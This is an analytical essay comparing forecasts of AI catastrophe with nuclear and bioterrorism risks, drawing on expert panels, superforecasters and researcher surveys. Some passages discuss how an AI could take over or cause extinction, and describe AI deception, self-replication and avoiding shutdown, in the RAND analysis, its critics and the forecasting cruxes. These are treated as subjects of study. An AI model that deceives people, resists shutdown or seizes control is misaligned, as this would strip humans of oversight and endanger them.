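Participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 participants, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. A separate question partly avoids this problem, because everyone could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks still came first, chosen by 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. But everyone on the panel worked on AI risk, so the result is weak evidence about what specialists in terrorism or nuclear weapons would choose.

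### How much of the figure is money?

An outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Suppose one expert sees a 1% chance that AI-assisted weapons will kill more than a million people, and a separate 20% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost more than $100 billion. The chance of at least one of these happening is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or about 21%. A second expert who reversed the two probabilities would give the same answer, despite considering mass death twenty times as likely. The study's averages combine such answers, and participants did not give separate probabilities for deaths and financial losses.

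The estimate for environmental harm suggests that the criteria other than deaths matter a great deal. Experts gave environmental harm from AI, such as the energy use of data centres, a 12% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 even with mitigations, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. They probably had financial losses or damage to ecosystems in mind rather than a million deaths. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in this risk, so the figure is less certain.

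Losses from cybercrime could reach the financial threshold if existing trends continue. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. In the United States, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert expected annual losses of $46 billion by 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Much of that would be fraud, which the Delphi study lists as a separate risk, and AI would not be responsible for all of it. But the figures cover only crimes reported in one country, and a single attack on banks or power networks could add far more.

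LEAP also provides a rough check on the Delphi averages. Its median forecasts imply about a 16% chance (62% × 25%) of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The Delphi participants may have been more pessimistic, or they may have counted intangible harms and the accumulated damage from many small attacks, which LEAP's question about a single event leaves out.

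The estimates differ partly because LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

For these reasons, the Delphi figures are not comparable with forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2030. Their own figure of 21.5% is at least sixty times as high, but it includes catastrophes that qualify through financial damage, while the tournament threshold requires about 800 million deaths.

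Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how much of the 21.5% comes from events with more than a million deaths, and how often such events would go on to kill 800 million. Nobody has collected either number. If such events accounted for 1 percentage point and one in ten killed 800 million, the comparable figure would be 0.1%, well inside the tournament range. If they accounted for 10 percentage points at the same one-in-ten rate, it would be 1%, well above that range.

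### AI and human-caused epidemics

Forecasting a single route from AI to mass death avoids many of these difficulties. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached certain abilities. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

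| Assumption | Median expert: chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

As safeguards, AI companies keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Governments also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

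Together, these measures offset 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. AI could still account for more than the remaining 0.1 points, because screening would also stop people who had never used AI. If the same safeguards lowered the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still double the risk, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

The counting problem affects these forecasts too. If AI helped half of non-experts, about three quarters of the 1.25% would be due to AI, but a list sorted by weapon would put all of it under biological risk, while a list sorted by actor would put only deliberate attacks by non-state groups under terrorism. A later survey by the same institute defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so even a precise forecast of this kind would not isolate the risk of bioterrorism.

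One of the assumptions, that AI would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, soon came true. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 should then have been 1.5%.

Later forecasts did not rise to that level. After that result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the threshold was slightly broader (100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage). The panels differed, and some participants may not have known about the test, but the unchanged median suggests that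 people give a test score more weight when it is hypothetical than after an AI system has achieved it.

Answering questions on a knowledge test also differs from doing laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. About five people (6.6%) succeeded with the internet alone and about four (5.2%) with AI. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but with so few successes it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

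The median forecaster had predicted 12% and 27%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would forecast if a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. Forecasters expected a fivefold improvement in novices' skill to roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how much later models would help.

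These biological forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% a year come to about 1.5% and 7% over five years, for a death toll one tenth as high as the Delphi study's. The experts in the 2024 study of nuclear risk gave a 1% chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030. Unless the Delphi panel was far more pessimistic than these weapons specialists, biological and nuclear attacks account for a minority of its 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the rest probably comes from cyberattacks and financial losses.

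### Could AI use these weapons to cause extinction?

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI system could kill everyone by using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. It did not estimate how likely this was or ask whether a system would want to do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the research, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

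The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. The team considered pathogens a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer wrote that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate near 100%, but an AI system would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

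Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI system managed to organise it undetected.

According to Vermeer, an AI system in any of these scenarios would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. He considered extinction very hard to bring about but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". Two of the three methods could work in principle, so the findings are less reassuring than the article's emphasis on difficulty suggests.

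How unlikely this makes extinction depends on whether the four requirements are independent, as in Mueller's chain of hurdles for nuclear terrorists. Vermeer gave no probabilities, but if each requirement had a 30% chance of being met and all were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be about 0.8%. If any system capable enough to meet one of the three practical requirements would also meet the other two, the chance would rise to 9% (30% × 30%). People who worry about superintelligent AI tend to expect something closer to the second case.

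The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a system much more intelligent than the researchers need not use only the three methods they had thought of. Its main argument was that an AI system would not have to kill everyone to take control. Germany's bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. An AI system might also spread false beliefs or pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed.

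The Dutch example shows that conquest can require few deaths, but it understates the force involved. The bombing was part of an invasion by a large army, which then had to occupy the country and lost it within five years. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army and would have to keep control for much longer. But the reply does expose a gap in RAND's analysis. RAND tested whether an AI system could kill people who were still free to resist, hide and rebuild. People under the system's control would find all three much harder.

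A commenter on the reply defended RAND's deliberate focus on methods capable of causing extinction and asked the critics for a concrete example of another strategy. Another commenter answered that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill the rest, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI system in permanent control would have no reason to hurry. Both sides could be right, because they address different questions. RAND's analysis covers only extinction, but a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition even if everyone survived.

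Vermeer argued against shutting down AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommended cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. Most of these measures would reduce the danger whether it came from an AI system, a government or a terrorist group. They would do much less against an AI system that took control without nuclear weapons, pathogens or greenhouse gases. RAND's critics saw no reason why an advanced system would use only those three.

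## Why experts disagree, and what past forecasts show

The XPT offered superforecasters and experts money to persuade one another, but after four months of argument neither group had moved much. At the end, the superforecasters' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. People who share their evidence should usually end up closer together. Karger and colleagues write that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think people probably looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where they ran little risk of embarrassment.

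In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who fears only systems far more capable than today's would answer the same way. The overestimates are stronger evidence, since the tournament paid participants to predict other people's views correctly.

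### Explanations from the tournament

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two groups gave similar answers where past data offered a clear guide, as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed most about events without a precedent, such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI.

Different expectations of AI progress explain part of the gap. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, guessed that about half of the disagreement he met over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments. They also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than enthusiasts predicted. One person could not see how an AI could understand causality, and McCluskey persuaded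 him by pointing him to published work on the subject. But the organisers wanted participants to discuss dozens of questions, which left little time for such conversations.

Other results suggest that expectations of progress are not the main cause of the disagreement. The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for AI's scores on three tests in 2030. Their forecasts of extinction risk also stayed far apart when the organisers told them to assume artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. McCluskey's account suggests these findings could be reconciled if people expected the same test scores but disagreed about whether high scores showed general intelligence or narrow skill.

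A third explanation is that some people generally expect disaster and others doubt it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. The group medians fit this pattern, since experts' forecasts of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. The correlation could also arise because people who expect technology to advance quickly have reason to worry about several technologies at once. In either case, if all of a person's estimates rise by a similar factor, their ranking of the risks stays the same.

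Selection probably contributed too. The XPT found some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and people who consider such risks negligible seldom choose to work there. Some of the difference between experts and superforecasters may therefore have existed before the experts began studying these risks.

### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

A follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested several of these explanations directly. This was the project Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy,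 the foundation that paid for the project.

The participants worked on the project for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse of civilisation.

| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
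| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said that the arguments they heard did not cause the small changes in their forecasts. They put in many hours, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why they failed to agree. Each group could also summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

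The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups, or roughly 5%. Many questions about AI's abilities and its near-term effects on the economy would narrow the gap even less.

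The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views much. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that these beliefs depend partly on what peers believe.

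The two groups in the table agreed much more closely about the next thousand years than about the period to 2100. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it across the millennium. The thousand-year question also covered outcomes less severe than extinction or collapse, so the longer period explains only part of the closer agreement. The groups still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

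### Base rates and the burden of proof

These disagreements came from different ideas about which past events are a guide to AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. These starting points give very different base rates, because competition between species has caused many extinctions but no technology has ever caused human extinction.

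The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In the online discussion of the study, one reader suggested that they had to be, because they must explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. He thought this one was probably not good enough if it could not persuade people with excellent forecasting records to raise their estimates even to 1% or 2%.

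That reply would be stronger if a good record on short-run questions were evidence of good judgment about the next century, but later evidence from the XPT does not support that link. The reply also depends on the assumption that catastrophe, rather than survival, requires a long chain of events. The concerned group began the summary of its own case with the opposite claim, that survival requires many things to go right. A third reader noticed that the sceptics had left this point out of their summary of the concerned group's views.

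A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance:

0.25^5 = about 0.1%

Now suppose that avoiding one requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance:

1 − 0.95^5 = about 23%

The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' initial forecasts. A person could find both sets of inputs reasonable, yet the resulting answers differ by a factor of more than 200. As with Mueller's series of hurdles for nuclear terrorists, the results also depend on assuming that the steps are independent.

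### How the choice of panel changes the answer

Researchers running the largest surveys invite everyone who has published in certain venues instead of hand-picking a panel. For AI Impacts, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

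Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects researchers' objections to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the survey for leaving out conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism.

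In its defence, AI Impacts says its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those invited took part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about those effects, the median answer was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

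The 5% figure therefore did not result from worried activists answering in large numbers. But the same evidence supports another of Dietterich's objections, that most respondents did not analyze the risk carefully. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the number may reflect a vague sense that the danger is real but small. Being asked for a percentage may also have raised their answers, as it seems to have done among the US graduates surveyed alongside the XPT.

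Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that humans could always turn off, while the other expected advanced systems to act like agents and develop drives such as self-preservation.

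About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics averaged 3.3.

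Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term means that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. When Field had respondents read a short passage, their views barely changed, whether it warned about AI or came from an ordinary news article. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and stayed near 0.1%, which is further evidence against his explanation.

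The most selective group gave the highest median estimate. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views. The question also covered all causes, not just AI. Some respondents thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction, and one put extinction alone below 10%.

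| Panel | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI-caused extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with or without a 100-year limit | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 11 concerned experts, 2023 | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
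| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is about 200 times the lowest, although the two are for different outcomes. Such gaps can change whether AI or nuclear weapons ranks first if each danger's figure comes from a different panel. The XPT's nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear weapons a 0.55% chance, higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. Superforecasters gave nuclear extinction a 0.074% chance, about one fortieth of the AI experts' figure for AI.

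### How accurate the XPT's forecasts were

One way to choose between panels is to compare their past accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The next table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

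| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and if they are counted as a single result, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

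Forecasts of climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic, and experts were further off than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

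Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect the future to resemble the past have an advantage on such questions, but the two sides disagree about whether that expectation holds for AI.

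Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-run risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk, but those who were better at predicting events did not.

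### Todd's scoring of later forecasts

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the XPT. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
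| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

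Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's experts were less surprised by the mathematics than the researchers surveyed in 2024 were. Murphy and colleagues report that the LEAP experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

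Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued for rapid progress himself, so his selection may not be representative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more favourable picture of forecasts over a shorter period. In the survey it examined, the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points, but their other forecasts were fairly close.

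Todd acknowledges that most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by 2026. So they made larger mistakes about what AI could do than about how quickly it would change society. A forecast of catastrophe depends on both, and their underestimates of test scores show only that they misjudged AI's abilities.

### What quiet years can show

Years without a disaster are evidence for lower forecasts, but usually weak evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the observation under one forecast divided by its probability under the other. When nothing happens, the ratio in favour of the lower forecast is:

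(1 − lower forecast) / (1 − higher forecast)

Bunn's model gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, while David Albright put the chance of nuclear terrorism below 1%. Ten years without an attack would be about 1.4 times as likely under a 1% forecast as under a 29% one (0.99/0.71). Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible should then give the lower one a 58% chance of being right. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 90 years without an attack to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1, while a single attack would favour the higher one by 29 to 1.

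| Event | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Ratio for the lower forecast if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorist attack within ten years | 1% | 29% | 1.4 to 1 |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 1.25 to 1 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 1.03 to 1 |
| AI-caused extinction within ten years, at the same yearly rates | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.003 to 1 |

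The last row spreads the extinction risk in the XPT's forecasts evenly from 2022 to 2100. On that assumption, ten years without extinction would provide little evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were closer to right. Even survival to 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement, as Astral Codex Ten also notes. Both groups expected most of the danger later in the century, so the first ten years are even less informative than the table suggests.

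A sceptic would need far stronger evidence to move from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. A single observation would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Ten independent observations, each 1.7 times as likely, would have the same effect. Warning signs could supply such evidence if both sides agreed beforehand on what they meant, but the best crux in the adversarial collaboration closed only a twentieth of the gap.

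Some of the XPT's remaining questions will be more informative when they resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he does not, superforecasters will have given it only about 1.1 times the probability that experts did. Either result will still concern AI's abilities rather than its danger.

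### What faster AI progress implies for risk

Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, a person's forecast for AI has two parts:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | powerful AI by 2100)

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of being developed by 2100. Raising that to 100% would lift their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Rapid progress would make a large difference to their estimate only if it changed how likely they think catastrophe is once powerful AI exists.

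Faster AI progress might raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk by bringing dangerous systems forward. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and they gave severe harm from AI a 30% chance within a thousand years. A sceptic who moved that date into this century would have reason to raise their estimate of harm this century too. But someone who gave a low estimate because killing everyone would be extremely difficult could expect much faster progress and keep almost the same estimate.

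Surveys suggest that many people treat how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be as largely separate questions. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. But the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, those who expected general AI sooner tended to estimate higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25.

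Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress than experts do. In a LEAP survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. The explanation that superforecasters worry less because they expect slower progress may therefore no longer hold.

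Recent progress has made the danger seem closer to some specialists. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Meaningful" could describe a probability of 1% or 20%, so a few years without such a loss would not show whether he was right.

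Progress in AI could also lower some risk estimates. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would worry less if AI kept improving for years without showing dangerous abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Capable systems that did not show those abilities would be better evidence of safety than weak ones, which could not have done much harm.

Faster AI progress affects rankings most clearly over short periods. The XPT's superforecasters placed most of the AI risk late in the century. If powerful systems arrive decades earlier than they assumed, some of that risk shifts into the next ten or twenty years. AI could then rank above nuclear war in a forecast for 2040, even if the total AI risk to 2100 stayed the same.

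## Whether technologists underestimate the risks of their own field

Panels of experts can differ by a factor of 200 on the danger from AI, and some of those panels consist of people who build the technology they are judging. If that work makes people too confident, a government should treat AI researchers' forecasts of AI risk as too low and adjust them upwards before comparing AI with war or terrorism. The case for such an adjustment runs as follows:

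1. People who fear a technology are less likely to choose a career building it.
2. People who build a technology get used to it and feel in control of it, so it seems safer to them.
3. Their income and status depend on the work continuing, which gives them a motive to believe it is safe.
4. Their training covers how the technology works, but not how attackers or whole societies will use it.
5. Therefore, builders on average put the risk below its true level.

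These premises are reasons to expect builders to worry less than other people, but other people might worry too much. Concluding that builders underestimate the risk also requires some evidence of how large it is.

The four mechanisms predict different things, so evidence can support one without supporting the rest.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it is strong |
|---|---|
| Selection | Future builders worry less than their peers before their training starts |
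| Familiarity and control | Worry falls the longer people work on the technology |
| Income and status | People whose employers profit from the technology worry less than colleagues with the same training |
| Narrow training | Builders notice technical faults but overlook misuse and effects on society |

### The argument applied to AI

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, a passage cut from a paper he drafted in 2018, that cognitive biases could lead developers to underestimate the risks of their own systems. He expected developers to judge safety by intuition, because no mature science exists for measuring it. Intuition can be distorted by the illusion of control, in which people overrate their own chance of success, and by the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they see often. Critch wrote that developers' months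 of contact with a system "could bias them toward believing it is safe for deployment". He also expected teams to keep investing in a design that was proving hard to make safe, a habit that researchers have documented in software projects.

Critch chose biases that had held up well in repeated experiments, but those experiments did not test AI developers judging AI. The mere-exposure experiments measured how much people liked something, not how probable they thought it was. Critch also cites optimism bias, the belief that one is less likely than one's peers to suffer misfortune. This bias fits poorly with underestimating the risk of extinction, which would affect everyone equally, and better with a developer's belief that rival companies' systems are the dangerous ones.

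Estimates may also be low because some academics state a lower probability than they believe. In his account of the draft's history, Critch recalls that as late as 2018 academics were reluctant to acknowledge any extinction risk from AI because of "fear of looking weird".

People who keep building a technology do not necessarily think its risks are low. In an online discussion, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*, one commenter suggested that researchers know the risks and carry on out of curiosity, ambition or a desire for wealth. Another replied that most of them do not consider their own research dangerous. Each explanation could be true of some researchers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk while their companies were building more capable systems.

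### Nuclear waste, reactors and X-rays

Nuclear risk is the best place to look for these mechanisms outside AI, because researchers have studied scientists' views of it for decades. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Physicists, chemists and engineers saw less risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than life scientists did. Physical scientists are closer to the technology, but many have never worked on a reactor, so they are only a rough stand-in for the people who build it. Life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented, so some of the gap may come from values or general outlook.

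The survey's results on employers are more relevant to the argument. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants or in federal organisations or private laboratories. This is what we would expect from the income mechanism. However, scientists also choose their employers, and someone untroubled by nuclear power is more likely to accept a job that involves it.

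The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found evidence of selection at an even earlier stage. In a study of secondary school students aged 18 and 19, described in his *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), those on courses leading to university science and technology were much less concerned about nuclear technology than other students, although they had no expert knowledge yet. This difference was even larger than the one between boys and girls, which is regularly found in research on radiation risks.

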